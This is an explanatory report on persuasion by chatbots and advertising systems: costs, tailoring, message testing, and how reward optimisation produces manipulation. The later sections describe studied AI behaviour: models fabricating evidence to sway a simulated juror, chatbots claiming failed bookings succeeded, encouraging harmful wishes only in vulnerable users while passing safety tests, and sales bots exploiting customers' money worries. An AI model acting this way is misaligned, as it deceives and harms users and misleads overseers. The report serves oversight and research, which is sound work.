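To find the price of a conversation, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, which comes to $3.68 each including about $0.05 for running the model. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect:

$3.68 / 0.05 = $74

The lower figure of $48 comes from recruiting people on a paid survey site.

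The 1 per cent was the lowest answer from twelve experts, whose median was 14 per cent. At the median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The estimate therefore doesn't show which method is cheaper. A "persuaded voter" here means one more person who agrees with a policy, which may not change anyone's vote.

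Scale is a further obstacle because few people take up the offer to talk. In a second set of Meta advertisements, Chen and colleagues offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, reaching 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000.

### People who have already come to the chatbot

One reply to Simon is that these costs will fall. Cheaper computing will hardly lower them, since running the model accounts for about 1 per cent of the $3.68. A model whose conversations had one and a half times the effect would cut the cost per persuaded person by a third.

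A company that already has users doesn't need to buy their attention, but people seldom raise the subject, a problem Velez and colleagues also ran into. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent included requests for advice on how to vote. Nearly 6 per cent touched on politics, policy or social issues broadly, which gives a chatbot with a general slant more chances to persuade than one with a single cause.

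Shopping is different because a customer who asks what to buy has already raised the subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured which products people chose. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored products first, 26.8 per cent of participants picked one. When it also argued for them, 55.5 per cent did, even though the products were labelled "Sponsored" and the researchers had warned participants that the chatbot would promote some of them. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the figure to 40.7 per cent. As in the basic income experiment, covert persuasion was weaker than open persuasion, but here it still had a large effect.

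## How much tailoring and testing add

"Personalisation" refers to two different practices. In one, a writer or a language model uses information about the reader, such as age, party or personality, to tailor the message. In the other, a system tries many messages, records how people respond and shows each person whatever has worked on similar people, without anyone needing to know why it works.

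Tailoring or testing is worthwhile only if it works better than sending everyone one good message. If a generic appeal moves people by 8 points and a tailored one by 8.5, tailoring has added half a point, however persuasive the tailored appeal looks on its own. Many studies compare tailored messages with something other than a good generic one, which explains much of the disagreement about how well tailoring works.

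### Psychological targeting on Facebook

Tailoring messages to personality became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted of swaying voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes those claims as most likely exaggerated.

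The best-known field evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook let advertisers select users by what they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database of people's likes and personality questionnaire answers to work out which likes went with which traits. Liking "Stargate", for example, went with introversion. They then ran three advertising campaigns.

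The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women. Some advertisements were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and each kind went to both audiences. Matched advertisements led to about 151 purchases per million women reached and mismatched ones to about 98, a difference of 54 per cent. Clicks didn't differ. The second campaign, for a crossword app, tailored advertisements to openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. Matching raised installations by 31 per cent overall, but the effect came from people low in openness, of whom 0.96 per cent installed the app after the matching advertisement and 0.41 per cent after the mismatched one. Among people high in openness, the figures were 0.48 and 0.53 per cent, a difference well within chance.

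Neither campaign included a neutral advertisement, so it's unclear whether matching helped or mismatching hurt. The third campaign used the company's standard text for a puzzle game as its baseline. The audience was fairly introverted, and a gentler text ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?") raised installations by 15 per cent. Because the campaign compared only two texts, the gentler one may have been the better advertisement for any audience. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that this isn't the whole explanation.

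In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a letter to the journal that had published the study. Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, rather than to a random part of the audience, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people.

Suppose two advertisements are equally persuasive. After seeing either one, frequent shoppers buy at a rate of 3 in 10,000 and everyone else at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If half of the first advertisement's viewers are frequent shoppers, its overall purchase rate will be 2 in 10,000. If a quarter of the second's viewers are frequent shoppers, its rate will be 1.5 in 10,000. The first will look a third more effective only because a larger share of its viewers are frequent shoppers.

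Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, but their own figures show uneven delivery in the crossword campaign. In the low-openness audience, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. An even random split would not have produced those numbers, though they don't prove that the two advertisements reached different kinds of people.

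Braun and Schwartz (2024) call the problem divergent delivery. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) used Meta's internal data to measure how common it is. Gordon, one of the three original critics, is a co-author, and the other four authors work for Meta at least part-time. In 181,890 A/B tests by advertisers, they compared 86 characteristics of the people who saw each version. The groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22 per cent of these comparisons. In 3,204 lift tests, where Meta withholds a campaign from a random control group, the figure was 0.16 per cent.

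Burtch and colleagues point out that divergent delivery is deliberate and suits most advertisers, who want to know how an advertisement will perform with Facebook's targeting included. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the wording itself persuades. Giving both versions identical settings, including where they may appear, reduced the imbalance, but only three tests in the sample met the strictest conditions. The data are from 2025 and can't establish what happened in the 2017 study, but they do mean that an overseer should not accept an ordinary platform A/B test as proof that tailored wording works.

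### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Experiments with language models avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide at random who reads what. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 wrote messages for particular personalities, moral outlooks and political leanings. One prompt simply asked for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of 33 tests of matching, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

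Most of those tests asked whether, for example, extraverts preferred the extraverted advertisement more than introverts did. Only the last study, with 297 people, included generic advertisements. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers the difference was $5, which could have been due to chance. Matz, Teeny and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to tailor than a pair of shoes. They also acknowledge that most of their results can't separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one.

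Simchon and colleagues used the same kind of baseline. In their first two experiments, 440 and 804 people in Britain rated the persuasiveness of ten real political advertisements on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings fell by about 0.07 or 0.08 points for each standard deviation between a person's openness and the openness an advertisement appealed to. The drop was 0.03 points for advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness. The researchers calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. They count a person as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement crosses the middle of the scale, which is a much weaker effect than a changed vote.

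*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella et al., 2025) also compared matched with mismatched advertisements. The advantage that remained after warnings was therefore that of matched advertisements over mismatched ones.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked Americans to divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities, each promoted in a short social media post. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone quite different. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

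In the second of the two studies, readers rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Comparing only the correctly and wrongly tailored posts would suggest that tailoring adds 0.38 points, even though readers rated the correctly tailored posts no more persuasive than the generic ones.

Other experiments comparing tailored messages with generic ones have found small gains or none. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 the political and demographic details of 8,587 people and had it write a message for each reader in real time. Tailored messages raised support for a policy position by 4.8 percentage points, and the best generic messages raised it by 6.2. The p-value of 0.23 implies a range from about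 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better for tailoring. This range includes the gain of less than half a point found in later studies of chatbot persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Those later studies used several methods of tailoring. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises such work, in which researchers supplied people's demographic details or initial attitudes through the model's instructions, further training and a personalised reward model.

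In a conversation, the untailored baseline also adapts to the user, because a chatbot without a profile still reads her replies and can answer her particular objections. A profile adds only what she hasn't already revealed, and the model may learn little from her age or party about why she opposes a policy.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people, sometimes with details such as its opponent's age and political affiliation. With these details, it was more persuasive than human debaters who lacked them in 64 per cent of cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, its lead over human debaters was not statistically significant. Measuring what the details added requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them, because one significant result and one non-significant result can easily come from effects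 of similar size.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by AI with ones written by human experts. When both were tailored to the reader's personality, 400 participants were evenly split, choosing the AI's version 51.1 per cent of the time. In a second study, the advertisements used general principles of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, and 800 participants chose the AI's version 59.1 per cent of the time. These results don't show that general appeals work better than tailored ones, because the two studies used different materials and each compared AI and human advertisements of the same kind.

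### Ratings, money and personal data

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because studies measure different outcomes. Matz, Teeny and colleagues found larger effects on ratings than on willingness to pay. In their strictest test of matching, where each person saw only one version, ratings improved but the amounts people said they would spend or give did not clearly change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports similar results from charity conversations, where a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

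Ratings can miss effects as well as exaggerate them. In the second study by Caffier and colleagues, tailored posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus and generic posts 11.1 per cent, although readers rated GPT-4.5's two kinds of post as equally persuasive. The gain is worth about a quarter of a cent per post, and the first study found no gain. The second study used new human writers who addressed people like themselves, which may have helped, but it reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first.

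The studies also differ in the kind of personal data they use. Matz and colleagues used personality, Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic and political details, and Caffier and colleagues used 24 broad groups. Chatbots now have richer data, since products such as Claude and ChatGPT store memories of their users and draw on them in later answers, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes. Researchers have hardly studied what this adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

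### Choosing messages by testing them

The second practice starts from measured results. Suppose message A raises support for a policy by 3 points among Democrats and 1 point among Republicans, while message B does the reverse. If the two groups are the same size, each message raises support by an average of 2 points, and sending each group its better message raises it by 3. Targeting adds to the effect only when different people respond best to different messages. If A is the better message in both groups, targeting adds nothing, even when one group is much easier to persuade than the other.

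Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this approach in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They first measured how American survey participants responded to a set of political advertisements, then used machine learning to predict which advertisement would work best for each new person. They compared this targeting with two alternatives: showing everyone the advertisement that had tested best, and choosing one at random. When all the advertisements addressed the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives.

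Targeting helped mainly on one of two issues. Velez and colleagues note that both random and targeted advertisements changed opinions on universal basic income, but only targeted ones clearly shifted opinions on an immigration policy. Using more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable further gain, so a campaign may get most of the benefit from one simple characteristic, such as party membership.

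Testing can also help a campaign that sends everyone the same message. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments by American campaigns, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements' effects varied by a small but useful amount, and common theories of persuasion were poor predictors of which would do best, so campaigns have to test to find the better ones. The researchers add that the benefit of testing goes mostly to campaigns with enough money to show the best advertisement widely.

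### The best of many variants

A simple calculation shows how much testing can add. Suppose messages raise support by 2 points on average, and their true effects vary around that average with an SD of 0.5. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the expected effect of the message that wins the test is:

expected effect = 2 + ρ × 0.5 × m(n)

Here m(n) is how far the highest of n random draws lies above the average, in SDs. It is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. ρ is the correlation between the test results and the true effects. It is 1 if the results contain no noise and about 0.71 (the square root of a half) if noise makes up half of their variance.

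| Variants tested | Winner's effect with a perfect test | Winner's measured effect in a noisy test | Winner's true effect in a noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

With a perfect test, the first ten variants add about 0.8 points, the next ninety add 0.5 and the next nine hundred add less than 0.4. A generative model can write a thousand variants for almost nothing, but most of the gain comes from the first few dozen. If the variants are close paraphrases, their effects will vary less and the gain will be smaller. A longer search would be more useful if a few messages were far better than expected under a normal distribution.

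When a test is noisy, the winning variant's measured effect also overstates its true effect, as happened with Ash's winning prompts. The apparent best of ten variants scores 3.1 in the test but has a true effect of about 2.5. A second test should therefore give about 2.5, and the drop doesn't mean the audience has tired of the message. Anyone who receives a report on a winning variant should ask for its result on new people.

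Testing more variants can even lead a campaign to pick a less effective one if the number of participants is fixed. Suppose participants' answers have an SD of 25 points on a 100-point scale. With ten variants and 25,000 participants, each variant gets 2,500, and half of the variance between the variants' results is noise. With 100 variants, each gets only 250, and the noise grows. The winner will appear to have an effect of about 6.2 points, but its true effect will be about 2.4, slightly less than that of the winner from ten.

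Targeting faces the same limit. Finding the best message for each of ten groups takes ten comparisons, each with a tenth of the people. This may be one reason Tappin and colleagues found no gain from targeting on extra characteristics. Advertising software can waste fewer impressions by moving them away from weak variants as results arrive, and a large platform has far more people to test on than any survey does.

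A reward model, like the one behind Meta's AdLlama, makes choosing a text cheaper because it scores texts without showing them to anyone. Even if its scores correlated at only 0.2 with the true effects, picking the highest-scoring of 100 texts would raise the expected effect from 2 to 2.25 points.

### Long-run tailoring from behavioural records

Platforms can combine tailoring and testing by using years of behaviour to predict which message will work on a particular person. Meta summarises what it knows about each user in a list of 72 numbers, and Burtch and colleagues say this list contains nearly everything relevant to targeting advertisements. Public experiments have mostly used a short questionnaire instead.

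The closest public evidence is about which advertisements people see. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension replaced the advertisements Facebook had chosen for them with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. The group's clicks on advertisements fell by 0.25 standard deviations over six weeks, and in the longer run they spent 13 per cent less time active on Facebook.

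Behavioural targeting therefore changes behaviour, and by more than tailored wording has in most experiments. But the extension changed the product as well as the message. A dog owner is less likely to click on an advertisement for fishing rods than one for dog food, however well it is written. The experiment can't show what Facebook would gain by describing the same dog food differently to each owner.

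The effect of long acquaintance with a chatbot is almost as hard to assess. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants who already used another AI model supplied a document, written by that model, listing their preferences and instructions. The secret persuasion still had very little effect. But the researchers asked every group for such a document, so the experiment doesn't show whether having it made the chatbot more persuasive.

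Some researchers are building systems that adapt to personality during the conversation. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained one to ask for charitable donations. It re-estimates the donor's personality after each exchange and chooses among 27 strategies. It received higher rewards than a version without the personality estimates, but a language model played the donors, so the result is not evidence of how people would respond.

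A platform could measure how much tailoring adds to testing by running an experiment on its own users. It would randomly divide the audience for one product into three groups. The first would see the wording that had tested best overall, the second the wording that each person's record predicted would work best, and the third no advertisement for the product. Everyone in the first two groups would have to see the advertisement equally often, so that delivery software couldn't pick a different audience for each wording. The platform would then compare the groups' purchases over several months. No platform appears to have published such a comparison, and outside researchers can't run one without the behavioural records.

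## Telling when optimisation has become manipulation

An experiment of this kind would show how well a message worked, but not whether it worked by honest means. A system can learn to mislead people even if nobody asked it to. Suppose a charity trains its chatbot with a reward of 1 for each donation and 0 otherwise. An accurate description of the charity's work persuades 10 people in 100 to give, and the same description with an invented offer to double every gift persuades 12. The honest version earns an average reward of 0.10 and the false one 0.12, so training makes the false one more common. This reward, like the formula behind AdLlama, doesn't measure truth, so training would have favoured the honest version if it had brought in more donations.

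### Persuading a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this with 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger language model, that the defendant is guilty. The juror gives a probability of guilt after each turn. Every case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check each of the prosecutor's claims against it, whereas in an open debate it is much harder to tell an invented fact from an obscure one.

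The reward was:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in the defendant's guilt, and μ₃ is that belief after the third turn. The format score rewards the model for laying out its answer correctly. This formula has no term for truth either.

Before training, the two main models raised a stubborn juror's belief in the defendant's guilt by 49 and 37 percentage points, from a starting point of 10 per cent. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutor's methods into 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned because they distort the facts or coerce the listener. With training, the number of distinct misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25 per cent, and fabricated claims more than quadrupled. For example, in a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model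 cited surveillance video from a public house.

Honest argument also earned rewards, so the reward didn't favour dishonesty as such. In 8,800 games, the researchers looked for strategies associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for the strength of each case and the model's instructions. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger changes. Training could reinforce whichever successful methods the model found first.

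Some of the fabrications were probably mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions. Anyone who looks only for an intention to deceive would therefore miss some of the fabrications.

The experiment rewarded fabricated evidence unusually well, because the researchers told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object. On the other hand, the researchers may have undercounted misaligned strategies, because they classed appeals to fear and time pressure as legitimate. El-Sayed and colleagues include appeals to fear and false urgency among manipulative cues.

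### What reduced the dishonesty, and at what cost

Giving the models a list of allowed and forbidden strategies reduced misaligned strategies by 6 per cent in the smaller model and 14 per cent in the larger one. Training them first on clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought the reductions to 45 and 16 per cent. Both effects faded once the researchers trained the models on the juror's belief alone. Some models listed the forbidden strategies in their reasoning but still used them.

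A penalty in the reward had a more lasting effect. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that a judge model found in a game.

| Method | Misaligned strategies per game (smaller / larger model) | Persuasive effect (smaller / larger model) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief alone | Up by more than 25% | Up about 76% / 132% |
| Penalty and list of strategies | Down 56.7% / 55.3% | Up 27.3% / 26.0% |
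| Penalty, list and clean examples | Down 72.1% / 60.5% | Up 31.0% / 48.5% |

The combination in the last row gave the best balance, but the models gained much less persuasive power than they did without a penalty. A developer who wants honest persuasion may have to accept a less persuasive system.

Even with the penalty, a misaligned strategy increases the net reward if it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. The penalty also applies only once per game to each strategy, so inventing more facts after the first adds no penalty. This may be one reason the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. If a developer says it penalises false claims, an overseer should ask whether the penalty grows with the number of false claims.

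Training taught the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

### Competing for an audience

A company that accepts a less persuasive chatbot may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. El and Zou (2025) studied this pressure in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, and told them to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winning one.

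The paper's most striking result is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. In the other model's posts, the share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" in the paper's summary is an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. If there was one pitch for each of the 1,024 products in the test set, about 23 pitches would have been misleading before training and 27 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

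El and Zou conclude that competition consistently makes models less honest, but their figures support only the weaker claim that it can. Dishonesty rose sharply in one case, rose slightly in several and clearly fell in one. They also showed pairs of sales texts to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This suggests that the improvement in appeal carries over from simulated to real customers, but it doesn't show that misleading claims caused the improvement.

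### Singling out vulnerable users

A model that can tell its users apart can also learn to mislead only those who will rate it more highly for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users asked it to make a booking and the booking failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

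In another setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The researchers described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and had them approve of encouragement. The other users were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions left out that the vulnerable users were gullible.

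Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after training. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test questions probably lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The remedies had side effects. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, where they made up as much as three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

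The training experiments by Wei and colleagues, El and Zou, and Williams and colleagues used only simulated users. They show what training can produce when an audience rewards manipulation, but not how many real people would reward it or how often this happens in products.

### Why an average hides the problem

To see why training favours the selective behaviour, suppose harmful replies raise the approval rate from 0.5 to 0.9 among the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable and lower it from 0.7 to 0.3 among everyone else.

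| Who gets harmful replies | Approval, vulnerable 2% | Approval, other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.696 |
| Everyone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.312 |
| Only the vulnerable 2% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.704 |

Giving harmful replies to everyone changes average approval by 0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.4 = −0.384, while giving them only to the vulnerable users changes it by 0.02 × 0.4 = +0.008. A system that maximises average approval will therefore tend to give harmful replies only to the vulnerable users if it can recognise them.

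A chatbot trained to win users' approval can gain from manipulating susceptible users only if it recognises them fairly accurately. If it also gave harmful replies to more than about 2 per cent of the other users, the lost approval would cancel the gain. Information about users therefore makes selective manipulation more effective at raising approval. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about them.

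Average approval would rise from 69.6 to 70.4 per cent, which a manager might take for a small improvement. Detecting that change would take about 51,000 ratings per version, by the formula used earlier for advertisements. Among the vulnerable users alone, the jump from 50 to 90 per cent would be obvious after a few dozen ratings, but it would look like a large improvement. Someone would still have to read the replies to learn why these users approved of them.

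### Evidence since 2024

Ratings from real users can probably push a chatbot towards flattery, judging by OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025. However, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model targeted a vulnerable minority of users.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

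Williams and colleagues had assumed this pattern in their simulation. But users who send in ratings may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether training on these ratings would make the conversations worse.

A chatbot can also target vulnerable people because a company has told it what to sell. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They first checked which of two options a model recommended on its own, then instructed it to promote the other. In one example, a model that had always recommended a $420 refund told a customer that, with money so tight, the $150 travel voucher was the better choice.

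To measure targeting, the researchers calculated how much more often models used the customer's situation as a reason to buy when given the sales instruction, then subtracted the same increase for the matched message. For example, if the instruction raised the rate from 5 to 25 per cent for customers short of money and from 3 to 10 per cent for comfortable ones, the targeting effect would be 20 − 7 = 13 percentage points. Across nine open-source models, the effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. Of all 15 models tested, 12 targeted at least one of these groups. One of the newest, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the assigned option, so developers can prevent this behaviour.

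The customers were again simulated, and the goal came from an instruction rather than from training on a reward. No public study appears to have shown a deployed chatbot learning from user feedback to single out vulnerable people.

### When the system changes what people want

In the examples so far, a system finds people who already respond to manipulation. It could also change people so that they respond in a more profitable way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) considers a recommender system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict.

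Suppose a reader clicks on half of the articles she sees, with no pattern. A system that predicts her clicks can be right only half the time. If a month of angry political articles leads her to click on nine out of ten such articles, the system will be right about them nine times out of ten without having become better at prediction.

Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a system's own behaviour changes the data it receives. They call the incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" when the system does not act on it. A system trained only on the next click gains nothing from a shift that takes a month to raise clicks, so the incentive may stay hidden. If developers start to reward the whole month's results, the system may begin to act on it. An overseer should therefore treat a longer reward period as a change in what the system is rewarded for, even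 if the target metric keeps its name.

Williams and colleagues tried training with rewards over conversations of up to ten turns and found no more harm than with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

Users can push back. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, extend their earlier model to people who also influence each other. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. Leaving friends aside, a user who clicks on a recommendation u moves to:

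new opinion = α × starting opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × u

Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.3. Suppose a user's opinion starts at −1 and she keeps clicking on articles at +1. Her opinion moves to −0.4 after the first article and −0.22 after the second, and settles at about −0.14. If she then stops clicking, the articles drop out of the formula and her opinion drifts back towards −1.

As in the earlier model, users can limit the change by clicking less, but friends who keep clicking still pass on some of the platform's influence. Clicking less also lowers the platform's click-through rate, so a platform that maximises clicks has a reason to overcome users' resistance.

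The drift back towards the starting opinion is an assumption. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt it, since people who switched off the ranked feed kept following the accounts it had shown them and their opinions didn't measurably move back.

### Which changes are legitimate

An overseer needs a baseline to call a preference shift harmful, meaning an opinion or preference that the person's current one should be compared with. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use the user's starting opinion as the baseline and count any distance from it as a loss. By that standard, a person is harmed when she learns from a good article that her medicine is dangerous.

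Suppose a town plans to close a street to cars, and we measure support on a scale from 0 to 100. Users of a feed start at 30 and end at 60. Similar people in a holdout, who don't use the feed, move from 30 to 40 because of conversations and local news. People who read all the evidence for and against the plan end at 65. The feed's effect is 30 points if we measure from where its users began, but 20 if we compare them with the holdout. Its users also ended up closer to the well-informed group than the holdout did, 5 points away rather than 25.

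Each baseline for judging a change in a user's opinion has a weakness. The starting opinion may be a product of earlier recommendations. A holdout group shows what the feed caused but not whether the change was good, and other people may still manipulate its members. An informed opinion is an attractive standard, but someone has to choose the evidence that informs it. If we ask users afterwards whether they are glad to have changed, their answer may reflect values that the system has also changed.

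In 2022 Micah Carroll and others proposed estimating, before a recommender is released, how it would shift users' preferences, and treating some shifts as safe, such as those that would have happened without the system. Williams and colleagues doubt that this or any other proposed remedy is enough without unrealistic assumptions. Any limit on how far a system may influence its users faces the same difficulty.

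One way around it is to judge how a change came about, as El-Sayed and colleagues do when they define manipulation. But manipulative methods and persuasive results don't always go together. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Others talked to a version with the same hidden goal but no such instructions.

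In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of replies from the version with manipulative instructions contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8 per cent from the other version. Yet the two did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or took action. On some measures in finance and health, the version with manipulative instructions had a larger effect. An overseer therefore has to measure methods and effects separately, because a low rate of manipulative cues doesn't guarantee a small effect.

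### Signs an overseer can look for

Results by user group should cover groups that might be easier to exploit, such as people who mention loneliness, debt or distress. If approval or spending rises much faster in one group than in the others, that group deserves a closer look. The matched messages used by Jiang, Li and colleagues offer a more direct test, because changing one sentence should not turn good advice into bad. Both methods are limited because someone has to guess which differences between users matter. In the experiments by Jiang, Li and colleagues, for example, people who said they had nobody to talk to were not targeted, though one might have expected them to be.

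Unsupported claims are easier to count. A reviewer can check a shop chatbot's statements against the product's specifications, or a charity chatbot's against the charity's accounts. The trend across versions is more informative than a single figure. If the number of unsupported claims per conversation rises with sales, as it rose with the juror's belief in the Old Bailey experiment, the developer should find out whether those claims are producing the sales. This check won't catch a chatbot that encourages a user to drink without saying anything false, and finding rare cases requires large samples of conversations.

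The third sign is a gap between how people rate a conversation at the time and how they feel about it once they know the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on immediate ratings from simulated customers. Satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. By the end, the average value was below zero, so the customers would have done better to buy nothing.

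The researchers then collected ratings only after showing the simulated customer a likely outcome, such as whether the purchased television had the required feature. Human participants gave similar immediate ratings to the assistant trained on immediate ratings and the one trained on these later ratings. But they regretted their decisions 64 per cent of the time with the first and 23 per cent of the time with the second. Sharma and colleagues found a related pattern in Claude's conversations, where users gave lower ratings when there were signs of regret. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me".

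A company could ask a random sample of users again after a few weeks whether they regret their decision, once they have used the product or seen how the advice turned out. Their answers are most informative when they can check the decision against the facts, as they can after buying a television. They are less informative if the system has changed users' values, because those users may never regret the decision.

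## Working out what human reviewers can see

Checking a chatbot's claims for honesty means reading large samples of conversations. People overseeing such systems face separate difficulties of volume, recognition and speed. A company with too much to read can hire people or read a sample, but neither helps if reviewers don't recognise a harmful message when they see it, or if the system changes before they finish.

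### How much there is to review

Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, which IT-Online puts at about 0.5 per cent of all uploads. That implies roughly 37 billion uploads, or 400 million a day, though the total could be a tenth higher or lower because the percentage is rounded.

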